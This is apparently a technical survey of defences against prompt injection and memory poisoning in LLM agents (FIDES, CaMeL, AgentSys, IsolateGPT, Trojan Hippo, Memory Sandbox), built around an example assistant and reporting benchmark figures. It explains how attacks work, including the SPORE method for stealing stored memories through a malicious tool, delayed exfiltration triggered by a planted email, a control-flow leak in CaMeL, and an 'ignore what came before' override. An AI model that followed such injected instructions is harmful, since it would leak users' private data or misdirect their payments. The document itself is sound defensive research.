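In a form of endorsement, a policy can let a consequential action depend on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not on untrusted free text. An attacker can still flip the answer and make the assistant miss a meeting or add a false one, but can't use it to give the planner new instructions.

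It is less clear how much untrusted text an agent can safely see. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a proposal to let a coding agent see function names from untrusted documentation if each has at most 30 characters. He wonders whether a name such as `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which alludes to a command that deletes files, could cause havoc.

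*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer. The planner got stuck because it couldn't act on hidden yes-or-no results, so a relaxed version reveals them. The paper notes that a planner with unlimited questions about the same variable could eventually learn everything in it, so the relaxed version limits the number of steps and the reuse of each variable.

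### What FIDES and CaMeL guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that the tracking in FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, written d₁ ≈ d₂. Suppose the agent starts from d₁ and takes some sequence of steps, and let g be the effect of those steps on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that:

- g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every d₂ ≈ d₁

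Explicit secrecy means that if the agent took exactly the same steps with different secrets, everything public would be the same. It still allows leaks through the choice of steps, which may depend on the secrets. For example, if the assistant emails Bob only when Nora's bank balance is above £1,000, Bob learns something about the balance from the email's arrival, whatever it contains.

Full noninterference would forbid it. Some later papers credit FIDES with noninterference, but its theorem covers only direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues regard the full property as too restrictive. In practice, an agent that had read anything secret could then no longer call any tool that might write something public. Their proof also treats the language model as deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input.

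CaMeL has no formal security proof, and its researchers named one as an important next step. Garby and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for a small programming language they designed for agents, in which every value carries a label. Their theorem, verified by a proof checker, establishes noninterference for every program that doesn't use endorsement, including code that a model writes during a run. The guarantee doesn't cover information leaked by whether a program finishes, and it depends on developers to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

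### Results on AgentDojo

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. Aktagon reports 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. The 67% and 77% figures probably come from different versions of the CaMeL paper. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compares CaMeL with three simpler defences: limiting the agent's tools in advance, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. CaMeL was much more secure than all three, with a fairly modest loss of utility.

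According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the assistant quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the attacker's words in the answer as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment by following instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed.

For FIDES, Costa and colleagues used all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Limiting the tools in advance reduced this to 20, and FIDES with its policy checks reduced it to zero. The ordinary agent also had zero successful attacks once the researchers added the same kind of policy checks, but it then completed far fewer tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

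| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The policy checks were enough to stop the attacks, and hiding the untrusted text recovered some of the utility lost to the checks. Travel is the exception because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. The checks therefore didn't reduce the ordinary agent's utility there, while GPT-4o's difficulty with handles reduced the utility of FIDES.

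That difficulty shrinks with better models. With o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks and, averaged over all four environments, was 16 points ahead of the ordinary agent with policy checks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports a 75.7% completion rate for FIDES in a later test with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, but in that test a person could approve calls that failed a check. Some failures will persist with any model because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

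A few of the completed tasks succeeded partly by luck. One banking task was to change the user's password if a suspicious transaction appeared. The planner had access to amounts and dates but not to the subject of the untrusted transaction. It flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the subject, so no policy blocked the change.

The result of zero successful attacks has limits. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore matched exactly where attacks could appear, which nobody can know in advance for a real inbox. The tested policies did not check whether a tool's arguments were trusted, so the false address in Nora's notes could have passed them unless the confidentiality rule blocked it. The researchers also did not count some attacks that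 altered the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. The tested version also lacked the restriction on the reader's output that makes constrained inspection safe.

### What an attacker can still do

The reader is still as easy to fool as any other model. It can return a false value of the right type, and the policy may not block it. If the attacker is a rival bookseller whose address is already among Nora's trusted contacts, the false line in the notes makes the agent send the price list to that address without asking her. An attacker can also make the reader return an empty summary, so that Nora never hears about an urgent email.

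The changed payment document in CaMeL's evaluation is a harder case because the user had asked the agent to follow the document. Garby and colleagues found the same problem in their own agent, which resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following a file whose contents the attacker had replaced, and the agent had used endorsement to treat those contents as trusted. When it could not endorse content, the agent blocked the attack but also failed at legitimate tasks of this kind. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a general limit of information-flow defences, because several independently built systems fail in the same few places.

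A planner can give control back to the attacker by following a request too literally. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies and asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, so the file's text determined which tool was called, as in an ordinary agent.

Untrusted text may also reach the user, who can do more than the planner. Willison imagines an injection that makes the reader model encode private data as a meaningless string and show it to the user with instructions to paste it into a website to see a funny picture of a monkey. In Tallam and Miller's office example, a summary repeats a PDF's instruction for the user to forward the file to an outside address. Neither attack involves a tool call before the user acts, so the interpreter has nothing to check. An interface could label such text as coming from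 an untrusted source, but the user would still have to heed the label.

The third weakness is side channels, which reveal a secret through the agent's behaviour rather than through the data it sends. In Tallam and Miller's simplest example, a program visits a website a number of times equal to a secret number, so the site's owner can learn the secret by counting the visits. Error messages and running times can also reveal secrets.

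Garby and colleagues found a less obvious leak in CaMeL's tracking. It arises in a program of this form:

```
rich = True
check = True
if balance > threshold:
    check = False
if check:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("Balance is high")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the interpreter sets `check` to false and labels it secret. It then skips the line that would change `rich`. A skipped line changes no labels, so `rich` still counts as public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, no email goes out. The recipient can therefore tell whether the balance is above the threshold, although the interpreter detected no secret value in the message.

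They also point out that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a loop that retries after a failure, and that nothing tracks this loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. An outsider would have trouble exploiting either leak through a web page, because the planner writes its program from Nora's request, not the page. But a program could contain such a leak by accident.

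### When the session ends

These protections apply while the agent works on a request. Suppose Nora follows up with "and remember Bob's address for next time". During the session, the false address is behind a handle, and its tags show that it came from the shared notes. If the memory store keeps only the text of the address, the tags disappear when the session ends.

The next week, the software adds Nora's saved notes to the system message, as many memory systems do. FIDES labels system messages trusted and public unless the developer chooses otherwise, and CaMeL also assumes that the system prompt is safe. The attacker's address now counts as trusted, so a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients allows the document to be sent there. Both systems apply their rules correctly, but someone else has mislabelled the message.

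A stored sentence can do more damage than a stored address. In the first session, only the reader saw the attacker's words, and it had no tools. In the second, the planner reads them as part of its instructions, so the attacker can influence which tools it chooses as well as the values it passes to them. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that single-turn defences are not enough for agents with persistent memory. The store has to keep each entry's label, and the software has to give the planner handles in place of untrusted entries. PerMIT does this until someone confirms the exact text.

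## What do separate contexts for each task, app or user protect?

FIDES and CaMeL track individual values through a session. A coarser approach gives each task, app or user its own context or memory, so that text in one can't directly influence another. In Nora's assistant, a developer could separate the visit to the comparison page from other tasks, the browser from the payment app, or Nora's account from other people's. Each boundary stops a different kind of attack, but the false account number can get past all three.

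### A short-lived worker for each tool call

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call its own context. An ordinary agent keeps every tool result in its context, so it rereads an injected instruction at every later step. In the paper's tests of an undefended agent on runs of four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injected text arrived with the first result and 5.9% when it arrived with the third.

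AgentSys has a main agent that talks to the user and plans, and temporary workers that read tool results. Suppose Nora asks for the cheapest courier and its payment details:

1. The main agent requests the comparison page and declares the format of the answer it wants, such as a courier's name and an account number, both as text. It does this before the tool runs, so nothing on the page can make it ask for more.
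2. The program fetches the page and gives it to a new worker, which is a model with a fresh context. The worker receives the page, the format and a short list of the tool calls so far, but not Nora's request or the conversation.
3. The worker extracts the answer. It may call other tools to do so, and a further worker reads each result.
4. If a worker wants to use a tool with side effects, such as sending an email, another model called the validator first decides whether the call fits Nora's request. The validator receives the request, the proposed call and the list of earlier calls, but never the raw output of a tool.
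5. If the validator refuses, a further model deletes anything that looks like an instruction from the page, and the worker starts again with the same format. After a fixed number of attempts, the worker gives up and returns an error.
6. The program checks that the worker's answer is an object in JSON, a common format for structured data. It then adds the answer to the main agent's context and discards the worker's.

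The validator checks only the workers' calls, not the main agent's. An attacker may also have some influence on the validator, because the proposed call includes arguments that a worker chose after reading the page.

The check in the last step accepts any JSON object that the program can parse, even one without the declared fields, although Wen and colleagues describe the returned values as "schema-validated". Even a stricter check would let attackers write whatever they like in a text field. Wen and colleagues give the example of a name field that contains "Alice" followed by an instruction to ignore what came before.

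The courier page can mislead the main agent without containing an instruction, because "Harrow Parcels" and "4471" are the kind of answer the agent asked for. FIDES would hide the account number behind a handle, but AgentSys shows it to the main agent without a label. AgentSys manages only the current session's context, so if the main agent then saves a note for next time, the false number enters persistent memory as it did before.

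### Is isolation free?

Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate fell from 30.66% to 0.78%, while utility without attacks rose slightly, from 63.54% to 64.36%. They attribute the rise to the main agent's shorter and cleaner context. That would make isolation free, or better than free, but their own results with parts of the system removed suggest otherwise:

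| Version | Attack success | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |
| Isolation only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Isolation and validator, no cleaning of results | 1.54% | 57.66% |
| Isolation, with every result cleaned | 0.18% | 50.85% |
| Validator and cleaning, no isolation | 8.62% | 62.49% |

Isolation accounts for most of the security gain, but on its own it lowers utility by more than seven points. One likely reason is that a worker that doesn't see the user's request returns only what the main agent specified, and leaves out any other detail that turns out to matter. Adding both the validator and the cleaning step restores the lost utility. It isn't clear why they help when there is no attack, but they may stop workers from taking actions that the task doesn't need.

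The full system's small gain also depends on how the scores are averaged. The overall figures give each AgentDojo environment equal weight, though the environments differ in size. The percentages convert to 66 of 97 tasks completed by the undefended agent and 64 by AgentSys. AgentSys completed five more tasks across the travel and Slack environments but seven fewer across banking and the office workspace.

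Results for other models vary widely:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, AgentSys | Utility, undefended | Utility, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.68% | 2.54% | 70.86% | 76.68% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.79% | 0.28% | 84.75% | 74.87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.84% | 1.15% | 86.31% | 84.12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.90% | 4.08% | 74.49% | 72.68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.11% | 3.45% | 38.15% | 26.40% |

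GPT-5.1, the newest of these models, gains the least security and loses almost ten points of utility. That trade may still make sense for an agent that pays bills, especially since these attacks used a fixed template and a determined attacker would succeed against the undefended agent more than 3.79% of the time. But it is hard to argue that a cleaner context makes agents more capable in general.

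Wen and colleagues also tried attacks designed to defeat AgentSys, again with GPT-4o-mini. One told the worker to add an extra field to its answer, which raised the attack success rate from 0.78% to 1.43%. Automatically refining the attack text raised the rate to 2.06% overall and 6.94% in the banking environment. These rates are still low, but a single successful attack does the most harm in banking.

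### A separate space for each app

An agent may also need protection from the apps it uses. Many assistants load the descriptions and results of all their apps into one context, where any app can influence the others. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two invented ride-hailing apps, Quick Ride and Metro Hail. Quick Ride's description includes an instruction to add $10 to every Metro Hail fare. When the user asks for the cheapest ride, an ordinary assistant follows that instruction.

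IsolateGPT gives each app a "spoke", a separate operating-system process with its own model and persistent memory. A central "hub" receives the user's requests and passes messages between spokes. Quick Ride's instruction therefore reaches only the model in Quick Ride's spoke, which has no access to Metro Hail's fares.

Apps still have to work together. If Nora asks her assistant to email Bob the price list from her cloud drive, IsolateGPT proceeds as follows:

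1. A model in the hub plans which apps the request needs, using the request, the descriptions of the apps and the hub's own memory. It chooses the email app, with the drive app to assist.
2. The hub starts the email app's spoke and gives it the request. If the spoke needs stored data about Nora, the hub asks her before sharing it.
3. The email spoke asks the hub for a way to retrieve a file. The hub replies with the format for such a request and a temporary identifier, without revealing which app will answer.
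4. The spoke sends its request in that format. The hub shows it to Nora and, if she agrees, passes it to the drive app's spoke. The file comes back the same way.

Ordinary code handles the messages at both ends and discards any in the wrong format, so an injected instruction can't get one through. If a spoke requests something that wasn't in the hub's plan, the permission request includes a warning. For example, if Nora only asked for a summary of her inbox, but an email contains an instruction to fetch a confidential file from the drive, she sees the warning because the plan didn't include the drive.

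The separation also prevents accidental disclosures. In one demonstration, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The ordinary assistant included the surgery in the booking. IsolateGPT required permission before sharing the user's data, and when the user refused, the travel app had to prompt for the details it needed.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks with GPT-4 as the model. The attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time against an assistant without isolation. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning. The success rate for IsolateGPT therefore lies between zero, if users refuse every such request, and 7.6%, if they approve them all. Wu and colleagues assume that users refuse when warned, but did not test this on people. Willison's expectation that people learn to click "OK" applies here too, although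 people should pay more attention to warnings that appear only for unplanned requests than to constant ones. Users can also grant lasting permission for two apps to cooperate, but never for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

Results on how useful IsolateGPT is vary widely. In its developers' tests, it gave the right final answer as often as the ordinary assistant, including 95% of the time on tasks where several apps had to cooperate. But in two of their four benchmarks, the assistant only has to type out a given string with simulated typewriter keys. When Wen and colleagues ran IsolateGPT on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, it completed 6.25% of the tasks. CaMeL scored about 30% in the same tests, less than half its score in other reports, so the small model probably explains part of IsolateGPT's poor result. Still, AgentDojo's tasks are much closer to what Nora wants from an assistant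 than typing out strings is.

IsolateGPT doesn't try to stop an attack that stays within one app. A malicious email can still take over the email app's spoke, which can read the rest of Nora's inbox. The rule about irreversible actions is then the only safeguard that could keep the spoke from sending a message.

The hub's memory is another weak point. It keeps a log of what passes between the user and all the spokes, and a model summarises this log for later planning. Wu and colleagues treat the hub's data as vetted, but an app's answer to the user can contain a stranger's words, and the log would preserve them. In March, Nora's browser app would report the false account number in its answer. In April, the payment app would need an account number for Harrow Parcels, and the hub would supply the one in its memory. The hub would ask Nora first, but it would probably give no warning because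 the request fits the plan. She would have no reason to doubt the number.

### A separate store for each user

The third boundary is the most common in commercial products. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how three products separate people's memories. ChatGPT ties every memory to the logged-in user's account, and Claude also keeps memories private to an account. Mem0 attaches up to four identifiers to a memory, for the user, the agent, the session and the app. It keeps everyone's memories in the same physical database and filters them by identifier at each search, so the separation depends on the developer's software supplying the right identifier every time.

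When a person merges a personal account with a company workspace, their memories merge too, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. Users can also confine memories to one project, using a setting described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live*. For example, a friend's vegetarian diet can affect the holiday plans without affecting every later conversation about food.

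Separate stores stop attackers who sign up as ordinary users and try to reach other people's memories. They would have prevented the Discord attack on ElizaOS, which kept one history for all users. They also prevent an attacker from extracting other users' private records by asking the agent carefully chosen questions.

Separate contexts can't stop anyone from poisoning a user's own store, because the software checks whose memory an entry belongs to, not who supplied its content. When Nora's assistant saves the note about Harrow Parcels, the note carries Nora's identifier, and the filter correctly returns it to her. The attacker never needs access to her account. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, as well as memories the user chose to save. Anyone who knows a user's Gmail address can send text to that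 account.

### Stealing memories from an isolated store

Separate stores don't guarantee privacy either. In July 2026, Gao and colleagues described an attack called SPORE, in which the attacker develops a tool that the victim's agent uses. The agent is allowed to read the victim's memories, and the attack makes it pass them to the tool.

Many agents search their memory at every step using the latest input, which may be a tool's response. SPORE exploits this by using the tool's response to determine which memories the agent recalls. If the tool returns the word "diabetes", the agent's context fills with entries about diabetes.

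A simple attack would combine such a topic with an instruction to send back whatever the agent recalls. This works badly because the search takes the whole response into account. The instruction is the same each time, so different topics keep retrieving the same few entries. SPORE separates the two:

1. The first response contains only the instruction, which stays in the agent's recent context during the round of tool calls that follows. It tells the agent to call the tool again and include the conversation so far.
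2. Each of the next responses contains only a topic. The agent recalls matching memories and sends them to the tool with its next call.
3. Before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, commonly 5 to 20 per request, the tool returns text designed to restart the process later. That text goes either into the recent context, where each restart renews it before it drops out, or into the victim's persistent memory.

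The attacker wants each topic to reveal something new. If R(a) is the set of memories that the agent recalls for topic a, the aim is to choose topics a₁, …, aₙ that maximise the number of different memories recalled:

- |R(a₁) ∪ R(a₂) ∪ … ∪ R(aₙ)|

The attacker can't see the store, so SPORE estimates its layout from the memories already stolen. It looks for topics at the edge of a known cluster or for keywords far from every known cluster, and switches between the two methods when four attempts in a row yield nothing new.

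Gao and colleagues filled a store with 200 records from real conversations between patients and doctors, and used GPT-5-mini as the agent's model. They tested three situations:

| Situation | Requests that called the tool | Records stolen |
|---|---|---|
| The user calls the tool often | 200 | 80.0% |
| The user calls it occasionally, then continues in the same session | 20 | 47.0% |
| The user calls it once, then starts new sessions | 1 | 76.5% |

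The best of three older attacks, adapted for use by a tool, reached 30.0% in the first situation. The third result is the most alarming because the user called the tool only once. The planted entry caused the rest of the theft during 200 later requests unrelated to the tool. Those requests were on the topic the attacker had chosen for the entry, such as the user's plans for last week, so the agent was likely to recall it. With requests on less similar topics, the attack still took 42.0% of the records. This is also memory poisoning inside a correctly isolated store, since the entry that restarts the theft belongs to the victim.

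Gao and colleagues also built agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the memory. SPORE extracted between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records, depending on the platform and the situation. They used their own test data and did not attack ChatGPT or Claude, so the results don't show that either product leaks memories in this way. The attack needs a malicious tool and an agent that searches its memory automatically after each tool response. The stores were small, and one with thousands of entries would take longer to empty. The victim might also notice something wrong, because about a third of the later requests in the third situation didn't get a proper answer.

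Two defences based on language helped only partly. In the first situation, telling the model in the system prompt not to share private data reduced the share of stolen records from 80.0% to 32.5%, and using a second model to screen the tool's responses reduced it to 54.0%. Gao and colleagues recommend separating memory by tool as well as by user, so that a weather service can receive a location but not a diagnosis. IsolateGPT already does something similar. A malicious weather app could search only its own spoke's memory and would have to request anything else through the hub.

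### What operating systems separate and agents don't

Operating system designers faced the same problem when several people and programs began to share one computer. They solved it with the process, a running program whose memory other programs can't read. Programs can exchange data only through explicit channels, such as a file or a pipe that carries one program's output to the next.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to OpenClaw and three similar agents. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user, the software around it to the kernel (the core of an operating system, which enforces its rules), tools to the services the kernel offers, and the context to a program's memory. The paper checks the agents for nine kinds of protection that operating systems provide. All four lacked process isolation, because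 all the tools put their results into the same context and can influence one another through it. Summarising a long context sometimes removes a tool's output, but only by accident.

The researchers then attacked the agents, with the open model Qwen3.5-122B choosing the actions. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. These are the attacks that process isolation should prevent, where a "skill" is an add-on that teaches the agent a new task:

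| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user reads another's secret | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| One user changes another's data | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| One skill reads another's private file | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| A skill overwrites the agent's memory | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
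| One user lists the agent's other users | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |

The first attack required no technical skill. One user told the agent a secret, and another asked for it over a messaging app. These agents therefore lacked even the separation between users that ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0 provide.

NemoClaw runs all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. The sandbox blocked attempts to rewrite the agent's code and to steal passwords from the computer, both of which worked on OpenClaw alone. But all five attacks in the table still succeeded, because the sandbox put a boundary around the whole agent and none between its users, skills and memories.

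A better model helps somewhat. With GPT-5.5, IronClaw looked up the other user's secret but returned only a redacted version, while OpenClaw still disclosed it. The developer's choice of model shouldn't determine whether one customer can read another's data.

Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a context with only the data it needs, much as AgentSys does, and keeping a separate session history and workspace for each user. They also suggest labelling each piece of context with its origin. Of these measures, Nora would need the labels most, because the false account number reached her through a tool she meant to use and stayed in her own store.

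## What do simple rules about storing and recalling memories achieve?

Using labels requires software that follows data through every step. A developer could start with something simpler, such as a rule that the assistant saves nothing after opening the inbox. Das and colleagues tested four simple rules on their simulated email assistant against an attack they call Trojan Hippo, after the Trojan Horse and the hippocampus, a part of the brain responsible for long-term memory.

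### A memory that waits for its subject

The attack begins with an email that contains a hidden instruction. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the instruction enters the assistant's long-term memory, and the user sees nothing unusual. The instruction has no effect until the user raises a certain subject. If that subject is tax, Nora can discuss couriers and customers for months without triggering it. When she asks what she can deduct and mentions her income, the assistant recalls the instruction and emails her message to the attacker.

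The attacker can send Nora email but can't edit the assistant's memory, its system prompt or her requests. Das and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory. That assumption is generous to the attacker, although an attacker could learn much of this by experimenting with a copy of a public product.

The tests covered five subjects: finance, health, law, tax and identity documents. For each combination of subject, memory type and rule, a model guided the automatic search for the best attack email by scoring each variant from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements. Each percentage is based on 60 runs, with four unseen cases per subject run three times each. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker received all the personal details in the user's message.

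The assistant went through 100 harmless sessions between the attack email and the sensitive question. Without any defence, the attack still succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory. On GPT-5-mini, it succeeded in 85% of runs with Mem0, 80% with retrieved chunks, 60% with a sliding window and 15% with an explicit list. Das and colleagues also tried the emails written for GPT-5-mini, unchanged, on the larger GPT-5, where they worked in 70% of runs with retrieved chunks but in none with Mem0.

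The attack's success depended on the order of the harmless sessions, but little on their number. In 14 of 20 shuffled orders tested with the sliding window, the attack succeeded every time. In the other six, it succeeded much less often. The 100% for Gemini with a sliding window therefore doesn't mean the attack always works.

### Four rules

The attack needs three things to happen. The instruction must enter the memory, return to the context when the subject comes up, and make the assistant send an email. Each rule tries to prevent one of them:

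- The user-only rule keeps the instruction out of memory by storing what the user types and discarding the assistant's replies and tool results.
- The no-write rule also keeps it out of memory, by storing nothing more in a session once the assistant has opened the inbox.
- The length cap makes the instruction harder to recall intact by limiting each entry to 80 characters. A longer instruction loses its end or breaks into pieces, and a search may return the piece about tax without the piece about sending.
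- The sending block prevents the final email. Opening the inbox taints the session, and so does recalling a tainted entry. Anything the assistant stores in a tainted session is tainted too, and a tainted session can't send email.

These are the attack success rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Rule | Explicit list | Mem0 | Retrieved chunks | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
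| User-only | Not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| No-write | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Length cap | 85% | 20% | 30% | Not applicable |
| Sending block | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The user-only rule doesn't suit an explicit list, because the model chooses what to write in the list and an injected instruction can influence that choice. The sliding window has no separate entries to shorten.

Some attacks succeeded even under the user-only rule, which never stores the attacker's words. Gemini also leaked data in 5% of runs when it had no memory at all. This is probably because the attack email was still in the inbox and the assistant sometimes read it again. Rules about storage don't stop an ordinary injection like this, but the sending block does, because opening the inbox taints the session.

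The length cap made no difference to the explicit list. All its entries return to the context together, however short they are, and the search for better attack emails could also find shorter instructions. False facts need even less room than instructions, and Nora's note about Harrow Parcels, at 66 characters, would fit under the cap unchanged.

Das and colleagues prove that the sending block stops the attack. The assistant stored the instruction after opening the inbox, so the entry is tainted, and recalling it taints the session. The program blocks email from a tainted session, so the assistant can't send Nora's tax details. The proof assumes that no tainted text enters memory without its label.

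They call this a noninterference result, but it is narrower than noninterference in the usual sense, because an attacker can still affect what the assistant does. An email full of words about invoices could leave a tainted entry that the search returns whenever Nora mentions an invoice, and she could not send email in any of those sessions. An explicit list is worse in this respect because the whole list enters every session, so one tainted entry would block all email until someone deleted it.

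### What the rules cost

Das and colleagues measured utility on seven types of task. Apart from the length cap, which caused smaller losses spread over many tasks, each rule damaged particular types:

| Task | Rules that broke or badly damaged it |
|---|---|
| Recall facts the user stated | None |
| Recall such facts after about a million tokens of other text | None |
| Recall the assistant's own earlier suggestions | User-only |
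| Read the inbox, then later recall something from that session | No-write |
| Read the inbox and send a reply that the user dictates | Sending block |
| Send a reply using facts stored in a session that opened the inbox | No-write, sending block |
| Send a reply combining an email with facts from earlier sessions | None reported |

The sending block should also break the last type, because the assistant has to open the inbox before replying. The reported results may therefore understate how much the rule would limit the assistant in practice.

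The harmonic mean falls to zero when one type fails completely because it divides the number of types by the sum of the reciprocals of their success rates. If u₁ to u₇ are the success rates, then:

- H = 7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

Suppose six types succeed every time and the seventh succeeds half the time. The reciprocals of their success rates sum to 6 + 2, so H is 7/8, or 87.5%, close to the ordinary average of 93%. If the seventh type succeeds only 1% of the time, the reciprocal of its rate is 100, and H falls to 7/106, or about 7%, while the ordinary average is still 86%. As the seventh type's success rate approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit, so H approaches zero no matter how often the other six succeed.

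For Gemini with retrieved chunks, the length cap gave an average utility of 89% and a harmonic mean of 88%, but 30% of attacks still succeeded. The sending block stopped every attack, but its harmonic mean was zero. The user-only rule looks like a reasonable compromise, with an average utility of 89%, a harmonic mean of 70% and an attack success rate of 5%. Its main drawback is that success at recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25% on Gemini and from 100% to zero on GPT-5-mini.

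The user-only rule even improved some results. With Mem0, Gemini's success rate on two types of reply rose by 42 percentage points. Das and colleagues attribute this to a memory less cluttered with the assistant's own text.

The best choice depends on what people use the assistant for. Das and colleagues weighted the seven types for three kinds of user. Retrieved chunks were the best form of memory for all three. They worked best with the no-write rule for people who mostly want facts recalled, and with the user-only rule for people who mostly handle email.

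Neither combination suits Nora, who asked her assistant to find a courier and remember the answer. The user-only rule would store her question without the answer. The no-write rule, extended to web pages, would store nothing after the assistant opened the comparison page. Both would keep the false account number out of memory, but only by preventing the assistant from doing what she asked. The sending block, extended to payments, would let the assistant save the note but stop it from paying in April.

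### Taking away the recall tool

Das and colleagues focused on the memory itself, while Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, compared defences in several parts of an agent. In Leong's test, the attacker plants a fake compliance memo in a company's document store. The memo requires staff to forward all outgoing email to an auditor, whose address belongs to the attacker. The user first asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. After two unrelated sessions, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

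This is easier for the attacker than Trojan Hippo, because the user explicitly asks the agent to save the kind of rule that the memo contains. The document store also held only three documents, so the agent almost always found the memo. Leong chose nine open-weight models that reliably saved the rule, and ran each of them 40 times with every defence. The main experiment therefore measures whether a defence stops an agent from acting on a rule it has already stored. These are the results for the seven models whose behaviour was reproducible:

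| What the defence changes | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 99.6% |
| The user's request | Keep only the relevant parts | 100% |
| The user's request | Remove known injection patterns | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | Remove those that a small classifier flags | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | Remove those that a small language model flags | 100% |
| The system prompt | Add four security rules | 100% |
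| The agent's tools | Remove the tool for recalling facts (Memory Sandbox) | 0% |

The filters on the user's request could not catch the memo, because it came from the document store. The filters on documents never removed it either. The memo was written in formal regulatory language, and the classifier had learned from fewer than 60 examples. The larger models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the memo in all 50 trials and never flagged a harmless document. However, every trial used the same memo, and Leong did not run these models as part of an agent.

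Memory Sandbox worked because the agent could store the rule but not read it. The agent could still save facts and list their names, but the attacker's address was in the text of the fact, which the agent had no tool to read. For the same reason, the agent couldn't use its legitimate memories. An assistant with Memory Sandbox could not have told Nora which courier it chose in March, for example. Leong found that the models still attempted the ordinary email task under Memory Sandbox, but that task didn't require any stored facts.

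Memory Sandbox also left the memo in the document store. When Leong tested further models on Amazon's Bedrock service, three of them recovered the instruction from there. Mistral Large 3 found the stored rule's name in the list, searched the document store for the rule itself and leaked the email in 39 of 40 runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b leaked it in 22 of 40, after rereading the memo during one of the unrelated sessions. Z.AI's GLM-5 leaked it in 13 of 40.

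An experiment with GPT-5.1 confirmed the route. Leong changed the tools only in the last session:

| Tools in the last session | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| No recall tool | 74 of 99 |
| No recall tool and no document search | 0 of 285 |
| A recall tool that always reports that it found nothing | 0 of 210 |

In all 74 successful attacks, the model had searched the document store. When it had a recall tool that always returned nothing, it never searched the store. Developers who want to disable a tool might therefore do better to leave in place a version that returns nothing, though Leong tested this on only two models. These runs also took place before a bug in the memory tool was fixed, so the exact rates are uncertain.

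Warnings gave mixed results. When Leong marked recalled text as "not validated", GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each still leaked the email in all 50 runs. A system prompt that forbade acting on forwarding rules from memory prevented the leak in every run with GPT-5.1 but in none with GPT-4.1-mini. Leong also tried a filter that deletes any email address from a recalled memory unless the user typed it in the current message. The filter stopped every attack on three models, but an attacker could evade it by encoding the address, and it would also delete addresses that the user wanted the agent to remember.

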